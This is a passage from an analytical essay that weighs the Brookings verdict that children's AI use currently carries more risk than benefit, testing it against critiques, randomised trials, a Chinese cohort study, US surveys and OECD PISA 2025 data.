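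People speak loosely in live discussions, and Winthrop also mentioned potential benefits. But the wording matters because the largest harms and benefits are the possible ones. A stunted ability to think, or a good tutor for every child without a teacher, would matter much more than anything in the "observed" column. A premortem naturally produces more of the possible harms.

### What "at this point in its trajectory" means

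The official conclusion that risks outweigh benefits applies to AI "at this point in its trajectory". This wording could refer to the present or to the direction AI is heading. Brookings favours the second meaning in its slides, which describe a study of potential outcomes "if AI deployment continues its current course".

Researchers normally have to ask the same questions at least twice to measure change over time. Brookings conducted one round of interviews, so its evidence that things are getting worse comes partly from what participants remembered and partly from theory. In a passage quoted by Mutantfrog, Brookings describes a "flywheel effect", in which growing dependence spreads from schoolwork to personal decisions. Parents and teachers reported that students already use AI for "relationships, entertainment, advice, life decisions, and mental health support". This supports the claim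 that use has spread, but not necessarily that dependence on AI for homework caused it, since a teenager might start asking a chatbot for advice because friends do.

The forecast is also conditional. AVID Open Access' *Brookings AI Study, Part IV* quotes the authors' warning about what will happen "without proactive and comprehensive intervention". Such warnings are useful but hard to disprove, because if the harm never appears, the authors could say that people acted in time. The summary and slides give no date or measurement for judging when the risks no longer overshadow the benefits.

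### AI in schools and AI at home

The conclusion that risks outweigh benefits covers children's use of AI outside school as well as in it, as Winthrop repeated in Brookings' June webinar. Many news stories presented it as a conclusion about schools. Michigan Public's headline refers to "the risks of AI in schools", although the story itself refers to using generative AI "to educate children and teens".

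The authors have a good reason to include life outside school. In a passage quoted by Mutantfrog, they warn that concentrating on AI-supported teaching could hide how overuse undermines students' "very ability to learn". Homework also connects the two settings. One of the slides from Brookings shows that ChatGPT use falls during the summer, which suggests that students use it largely for school. (It doesn't show whether they use it to study or to avoid studying.)

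But the difference is crucial for someone deciding what a school should do. According to the report, many of the benefits come from narrow uses that teachers can supervise, while many of the risks come from wide use at home. A school that banned AI because of the headline could lose the benefits and leave most of the risks in place. In the June webinar, Winthrop mentioned an American campaign for a five-year moratorium on student-facing AI in schools. There may be good arguments for one, but the Brookings verdict alone is weak support because it doesn't separate the effects of AI at school from its effects at home.

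Press reports also differed in how strongly they stated the claim. Vilcarino wrote that the risk "outweighs" the benefits. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI risks in schools may outweigh educational benefits* was more cautious, adding that this could happen if schools did not manage AI carefully. Fortune (2026) came closest to the authors' reasoning, reporting that the "qualitative nature" of the risks overshadows the potential benefits.

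"Overshadow" suits an argument that one thing blocks another, while "outweigh" suggests that somebody has weighed the two. Journalists' switch to "outweigh" is understandable, though, because Winthrop also said "outweighing" in June. Earlier that month, Winthrop had told PBS that the task force examined how the benefits and risks "stack up against each other".

### Penuel's review and other criticism

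The National Education Policy Center, which commissions outside experts to assess think-tank reports, published William Penuel's review in March 2026. Penuel studies how education policies work in practice and previously directed evaluation research at a centre for technology in learning for 13 years.

Penuel (2026), in *NEPC Review*, praised the report's breadth but objected that it did not grade its evidence. The National Education Policy Center says this leaves readers "to draw divergent conclusions".

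Two readers who teach or work with teachers drew different conclusions from the report. Mutantfrog was convinced that the risks "far outweigh" the benefits, a stronger claim than the report's own. Beckermann stressed the word "can" in the title of the chapter on risks, "AI Can Diminish Learning if Overused with No Guardrails".

Grading the evidence would have helped most with the argument from kind, because readers could have seen how unevenly its three claims are supported. Decades of research support the general claim that children need relationships and practice to learn. The claim that AI is already damaging these capacities relies largely on participants' reports, and nobody in the study tested whether this damage blocks AI's benefits. The argument needs all three claims, so strong evidence for the first can't make up for weak or missing evidence for the others.

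Penuel complains that the authors avoided judging future benefits against current risks. This is a little harsh if it means they should have made a prediction, because nobody in 2025 could have made one with much confidence. But the authors could have said what would change their minds, such as a particular result from long-term studies or a fall in the share of students who over-rely on AI.

The National Education Policy Center reports that Penuel also found little guidance on how to choose between the 12 recommendations, how to carry them out or who should do so. Two teachers who agree that the risks outweigh the benefits have similar doubts. fitzyhistory calls the recommendations "largely abstract" and asks why schools would change now after resisting reform for a century. Mutantfrog considers them "wildly optimistic" given the power of technology companies.

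On PBS, Martin presented OpenAI's argument that AI amplifies ambition, and suggested that it could give ordinary students the kind of college application help that rich families buy from consultants. Winthrop agreed that narrow use can help reduce this inequality, but cited research on more than 300,000 college application essays, which seemed more creative after ChatGPT's release while their ideas became more alike. This is a fair reply about originality, but it doesn't show that a student without a consultant would have been better off without the chatbot.

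### The authors' defence

The authors had said from the start that they wanted to open a conversation, not settle the matter. This answers part of Penuel's criticism, because authors who want to start a discussion don't have to predict whether the benefits will eventually outweigh the risks. The aim is a weaker defence for not grading the evidence, because people can discuss a subject better when they know which claims are well supported. Brookings also wants more than a discussion, and on the report's web page it urges governments, companies, schools and families to advance at least one recommendation over the next three years.

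Some of the recommendations, such as protecting students' privacy in schools and doing more research on children's learning, make sense whether AI's benefits are larger or smaller than its risks. The verdict matters more for deciding how much AI children should use, because both too much and too little would be bad for them.

Winthrop stood by the verdict after Penuel's review. In the June webinar, according to Brookings's transcript, Winthrop said the task force's answer to whether AI in education was on the right track had been "no". Winthrop gave the same reasons as in January, that most children encounter wide AI and that the risks differ in nature from the benefits. But Winthrop also cited a "highly rigorous study" of a mathematics tutor built on Google's Gemini as good evidence for narrow, student-facing use.

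Schleicher, who heads the OECD's education work, reached similar conclusions in the same discussion. He reported little good from general-purpose tools in education and better results from tools designed for teaching. His agreement gives the study's conclusions some support, but it isn't fully independent, since Winthrop said one of Schleicher's colleagues had served on the task force.

Winthrop also argued that companies should build suitable limits into their products rather than rely on children to use AI responsibly. On this view, much of the harm comes from how companies design chatbots and how easily children can access them. Companies can change a product much faster than schools can change how they teach, so the balance between risks and benefits could shift well before anyone has measured the long-term effects of the chatbots that participants described in 2025.

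## What studies with other designs have found

The Brookings researchers didn't test what students had learned or draw a random sample. Since the autumn of 2025, other researchers have published trials, representative surveys and international assessments that do at least one of these things. Some of the results fit the claim that AI's risks currently overshadow its benefits. Others are much more favorable to AI, often because the researchers asked what a tool can do under good conditions, while Brookings asked what children's actual use is leading to.

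### Performance with AI and learning without it

A student with a chatbot can hand in better work without knowing any more, so researchers have to test students without AI to measure learning. Bastani and colleagues did this with Turkish high school students who had practised mathematics with or without a chatbot. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 secondary students in one Chinese county, who chose whether to use AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and randomly allowed about half to use ChatGPT.

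| Study | AI tool | Work done with AI | Later tests without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | General chatbot | Practice scores up about 48% | Exam scores down 17% |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Whatever students chose | Homework scores up 18% | Monthly exam scores down 20% |
| Contractor and Reyes | ChatGPT | Essay quality up 0.34 standard deviations | Test scores up 0.28 standard deviations at once and 0.21 a week later |

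Tremolada, in *Ai goes into the classroom and makes maths grades soar*, likens the Turkish result to taking the training wheels off a bicycle. The wheels don't always have this effect, though. According to Contractor and Reyes, the plain chatbot lowered exam scores by 0.19 standard deviations, but the version that gave hints lowered them by only 0.01, which is practically nothing. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. A gain of 0.2 would move an average student past about 8% of the class.)

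The undergraduates used an ordinary chatbot and still learned more, which seems to contradict the Turkish result. But they were about 20, earned more if they did well, and sat in a supervised room with little else to do. Most of those who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things, and only 9% had it do the work. That 9% produced far better essays than students without AI, but had lost the advantage a week later, when they wrote unaided. Brookings would expect this, although the 9% was only about six people.

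Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other randomised experiments that tested people afterwards without AI. Access to AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. That is a good result for education, where the median effect across 747 trials of all kinds of programme is 0.10.

This average and Brookings' verdict describe different situations, although they appear to conflict. The experiments include adults and university students, and many tested AI that researchers had adapted for teaching. They can show that AI is able to help people learn, but not that a 13-year-old with a phone will use it to learn. Contractor and Reyes don't conclude that widespread use will raise learning overall, because students outside a laboratory may use AI to spend less time studying.

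In 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan combined 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 standard deviations, more than four times the average above. The journal later retracted the paper, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*. GovTech reports that in 33 of the studies, fewer than 35 students had used ChatGPT. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, a critique of the paper, lists many mistakes Wang and Fan made when copying data from the original studies. Combining many studies therefore doesn't guarantee a better answer than Brookings' ungraded review.

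### Tutors and teachers

Purpose-built tutors have given better results with school students. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes how Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi tested one with 165 students in five British secondary schools. Some students chatted with human tutors alone, and others had support from LearnLM, a model Google had trained for teaching. When students moved on to a new topic, those with LearnLM's support solved 66.2% of unfamiliar problems, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors alone.

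This may be the Gemini tutor study that Winthrop praised in June. Matching a human tutor is impressive, but Google was testing its own product in a small trial that it called exploratory. The comparison also doesn't show how much either group gained over students without a tutor, and most children who might use such a tool don't have one.

A trial in Nigeria suggests that the software matters less than how people use it. In after-school English classes, teachers guided students through sessions with Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot. Contractor and Reyes put the gain at 0.24 standard deviations among 759 students. The classes also gave students extra teaching, which may explain part of the gain. Still, the result fits Brookings' idea of narrow use better than it fits a simple rule against general chatbots.

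Better evidence comes from six experiments in which researchers randomly steered people towards different ways of using the same tool, for example by requiring them to take notes. In four, people steered towards doing more of the thinking themselves scored higher on later tests. In another, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot, but their exam scores didn't improve. Telling students to use AI responsibly may therefore not be enough, which supports Winthrop's argument for building limits into the products.

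### When students choose for themselves

The Chinese study comes closest to testing the loop that Brookings' participants described, in which easy good grades lead students to hand over more and more of their thinking to AI. Using 30 months of homework and exam records, Strömberg and colleagues compared the change in scores for each student who started using AI with the change over the same months among students who never started. The two groups had almost identical exam scores beforehand, so the later gap is unlikely to be because AI users were weaker students to begin with.

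Average homework time fell from 64 to 45 minutes per assignment while homework scores rose. The loss in monthly exam scores grew for about six months and then levelled off. Losses appeared more slowly in college and high school entrance exams, which cover several years of work, so a ten-week trial would have missed most of these effects. Among students who had used AI for at least two years, scores were 18% lower on the college entrance exam and 24% lower on the high school entrance exam.

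About 81% of AI users finished their homework much faster than even the fastest students without AI, and did badly in exams. Strömberg and colleagues interpret this as students outsourcing their homework. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users had similar exam scores. By the end of the study around 80% of students used AI, so roughly 65% of all students in the county fit the outsourcing pattern. Brookings had no figure of this kind. The 65% estimate would exceed both thresholds in the earlier example of over-reliance, though those thresholds depend on made-up effects.

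There are reasons to be careful with these results:

- Students chose when to start, so some may have turned to AI because they had already lost interest in school. The researchers reply that only five students without AI had a comparable fall in scores within six months.
- Students reported their starting dates from memory, although teachers had told them to check when they had registered.
- The effect is extraordinarily large. A loss of 1.4 standard deviations, which is what the 20% amounts to, would take an average student to about the 8th percentile. The researchers point out that averaging across subjects exaggerates this figure, and that the loss within one subject is about half as large. Half would still take the student to about the 24th percentile.

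Even if the true loss is much smaller, this is stronger evidence of harm than anything Brookings cites in its summary or slides. It also fits Winthrop's idea of "cognitive stunting", because the comparison is with similar students. But if a student outsources geography homework and then fails the geography exam, that mainly shows that the student didn't learn geography. The entrance exam results are better evidence of a wider problem with thinking, because those exams require students to combine ideas from different topics.

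The World Bank, which develops and tests educational AI itself, notes as a lesson for researchers in *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* that while its staff and others were carefully designing AI tools, students were taking up ordinary chatbots on their own. Most trials help people decide whether to offer a particular tool. Brookings asked about everything children do with AI, so the Chinese study, despite its weaker design, is more relevant to its question than a trial of an AI tutor.

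### Differences by age

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026) looked for signs of AI use in ten years of records, covering 3.2 million learning sessions, from ALEKS, a mathematics program from their employer, the publisher McGraw Hill. Students can copy a word problem into a chatbot more easily than an interactive graph. If AI was changing how students worked, they should therefore have become faster mainly at word problems.

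After ChatGPT's release, time on the word problems fell by 31.3% among high school students and 26.9% among college students. It fell by only 9.0% in middle school and did not change detectably in Grade 5 (ages 10 to 11). Few younger children seem to have been using AI for this kind of homework, though it could be affecting them in other ways.

Younger students who use AI may suffer more than older ones. In China, students in grades 7 to 9 lost more in exams than those in grades 10 to 12. This fits Brookings' argument that children are still building the abilities that adults hand over to a machine. Schleicher made the same point to Brookings in June, saying that students need to learn to think before they learn to prompt. But high-achieving Chinese students also lost more than others, so strong skills offer little protection if students stop practising them.

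Brookings' verdict can now be compared with direct evidence on teenagers' learning. The trials and the Chinese study provide little evidence about five-year-olds, and the verdict for that age depends almost entirely on general knowledge of how young children develop.

### What representative surveys add

For the Pew Research Center report *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, and their parents. The survey ran from 25 September to 9 October 2025, as Brookings was finishing its interviews. Ipsos recruited the teenagers through parents who already belonged to its survey panel. McClain and colleagues can generalize their results to all American teenagers who live with their parents, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. A random sample of 68 students, the number Brookings interviewed, would have a margin of about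 12 points.

*A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help*, from the California School Boards Association, reports on a survey in which 54% of teenagers had used a chatbot for schoolwork and 45% hadn't. With a chatbot's help, 10% did all or most of their schoolwork, 21% did some of it and 23% did a little.

If "all or most" is a sign of over-reliance, about 10% of American teenagers over-rely on AI, far fewer than the 65% who seemed to outsource homework in the Chinese county. The two countries may differ, but the studies also used different measures. A student who uses AI only for the hardest questions might truthfully answer "some" and still skip the most useful practice. People also underreport their AI use. In the undergraduate experiment, 17% of students with access to AI said they had used it for drafting, but their chat logs showed that 29% had.

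The Pew survey also found that more teenagers expected AI to affect them positively than negatively. In contrast, the Brookings students' answers about risks mostly concerned harm to their thinking. The difference could come from the questions, because a student can name a serious risk and still expect AI to be good for them overall. Still, the Pew result makes it harder to treat the Brookings interviews as evidence that young people agree with Brookings' verdict.

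The Center for Democracy and Technology studied harm more directly in *Hand in Hand*, its report on the 2024–25 school year by Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee. The report used nationally representative surveys of about 800 teachers, 1,000 high school students and 1,000 parents. Brookings has cited some of the results, so the two reports are not fully independent. Half of the students said AI made them feel less connected to their teachers, according to MeriTalk SLG, and 70% of teachers worried that AI would keep students from learning critical skills. These figures show that Brookings' concerns about trust and thinking are common in the United States, not just among the people it interviewed.

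The best-known finding from the surveys is that schools with more uses of AI also have more problems, such as data breaches and troubling interactions between students and AI. For students, "high use" meant four to six school-related uses, according to Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025). Elizabeth Laird, who co-wrote the survey report, called the links "strong correlations", but the surveys don't show that AI causes the harm.

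Several things could produce such a correlation. A school with a lot of software has more data for hackers to steal, whether or not the software uses AI. A student who follows news about AI may notice more of both the uses and the problems. The incident could also come first, if a school starts teaching about AI after a student has made a sexual deepfake of a classmate. A larger sample wouldn't separate these explanations, but researchers could do so by randomly choosing which schools receive a tool first and then comparing the number of incidents.

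Summaries tend to lose this distinction between correlation and causation. CSBA's *AI’s risks and benefits according to teachers and students* quotes the report's phrase "correlated with heightened risks", but then describes the risks as increasing "the more a school incorporates AI". A head teacher could easily conclude that removing AI lessons would reduce data breaches.

### What the OECD found

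The OECD reached a more hopeful conclusion than Brookings from a similar view of the evidence. *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (OECD, 2026) concludes that generative AI can support learning when clear teaching principles guide its use. Without such guidance, students who hand tasks to AI perform better but don't really learn more. The report's editorial describes AI's potential to improve education "provided its associated risks are carefully managed". Brookings would agree with most of this, but it judged what happens when much of children's use is unmanaged, while the OECD concentrates on what education systems could achieve with good management.

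In the June webinar with Brookings, Schleicher also discussed how the use of technology in general relates to students' results. He said the relationship is "quite flat" when teachers direct the work, with benefits in some countries and none in others. His example was a calligraphy class in Shanghai in 2018, where pupils wrote with ink on tables with built-in scanners. The pupils saw feedback on each character, and the teacher saw who was struggling. For leisure use, he said, the relationship with results was steeply negative in every country. He added that the cause could run either way, since students who do badly may also turn to their devices more.

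This contrast resembles the one between narrow and wide use of AI, but Schleicher was describing data that largely predate generative AI. Much of the use that worries Brookings also falls between Schleicher's two categories. When a student gets a chatbot to write an essay at home, for example, the use is for schoolwork rather than leisure, but no teacher is directing it.

In September 2026, the OECD published results on AI from its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds. *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026) reports that more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part. In *International launch of PISA 2025*, Cormann (2026) compares the method to an opinion poll, since PISA's carefully chosen sample represents about 33 million students. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46% of students in OECD countries use chatbots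 at least weekly to help them learn.

The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reports that students who never or almost never used AI to draft written assignments scored 509 in science, while those who did so daily or almost daily scored 481. Schleicher equates 20 points with about a year of learning, so the 28-point gap is equivalent to nearly a year and a half.

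Results vary with what students use AI for. In most countries, students who used AI for specific schoolwork tasks did worse than those who didn't. But students who used it weekly to help them learn in general scored about the same as non-users, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*. Frequent users who had learned at school to judge the quality of AI's answers did slightly better than students who rarely or never used it. These results are consistent with Brookings's view of which uses are worrying, but they give little support to a negative verdict on student use overall.

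These are still correlations, and students who find writing difficult have more reason to ask AI for a draft. Schools with better-off students also teach the critical use of AI more often, which could partly explain why students who learn it do better. One OECD summary reads "higher performing students tend to be those who do not use artificial intelligence", which leaves out the difference between drafting and learning.

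PISA also offers a rough check on the size of the Chinese result. Its scales originally had a standard deviation of 100 points, so a loss of 0.7 standard deviations would be about 70 points. If a third of students in OECD countries had lost that much, the average would have fallen by about 23 points. Between 2022 and 2025, it fell by 3 points in science, 9 in mathematics and 14 in reading, and reading scores had been falling before ChatGPT. Many students may not have used AI long enough by 2025 for the full effect to appear, but a third of students in OECD countries had clearly not lost 70 points by then.

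### How much depends on the tools of 2025

Most of the newer studies cover the same period as Brookings' interviews. Students took the PISA tests in 2025, the Pew survey ended that October, and the Chinese records stop in June. So newer technology can't explain why some of the results are more positive than Brookings' conclusion. All of these studies are also becoming outdated at the same time. The next large PISA release on learning in the digital world is due in May 2027, about two years after the students took the tests (OECD, 2026).

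Use was also growing quickly. In 2024, 26% of American teenagers said they had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, and a year later 54% said they had used a chatbot of any kind for it, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). The second question was broader, so use may not have doubled, but 2025 estimates of how many children use AI are probably too low now.

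Some of Brookings' findings depend heavily on the products. Free chatbots have become more accurate, which weakens the concern about wrong answers. Companies could also make AI companions less agreeable, add better safeguards for children or have chatbots give hints, as in the Turkish experiment. A tutor that performed well in 2025 would probably perform better with a newer model, though students might still prefer a chatbot that gives them the answer.

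The need for practice depends much less on the model. Strömberg and colleagues cite research from 2006, long before ChatGPT, finding that students remember more when they test themselves than when they only reread. A more accurate chatbot doesn't change this, and may tempt more students to skip the work. Students in the Chinese county took up AI faster around the time the company DeepSeek released its improved models.

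However, students and teachers can adapt. The drop in exam scores after five months of AI use shrank from about 25% for students who started in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025. Over the same period, AI use spread from very few students to about 80%, so the loss across the county still grew.

Researchers need faster studies to keep up with such changes. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes one approach, in which teachers ran parallel randomised trials of an AI tutor called Medly in biology, chemistry and physics. Students preparing for GCSEs, the exams that English students take at about 16, either used the tutor or revised in their usual way. Such trials can test a version of a product while schools are still using it. They are much less suited to finding damage that takes two years to appear, as it did in the Chinese entrance exams.
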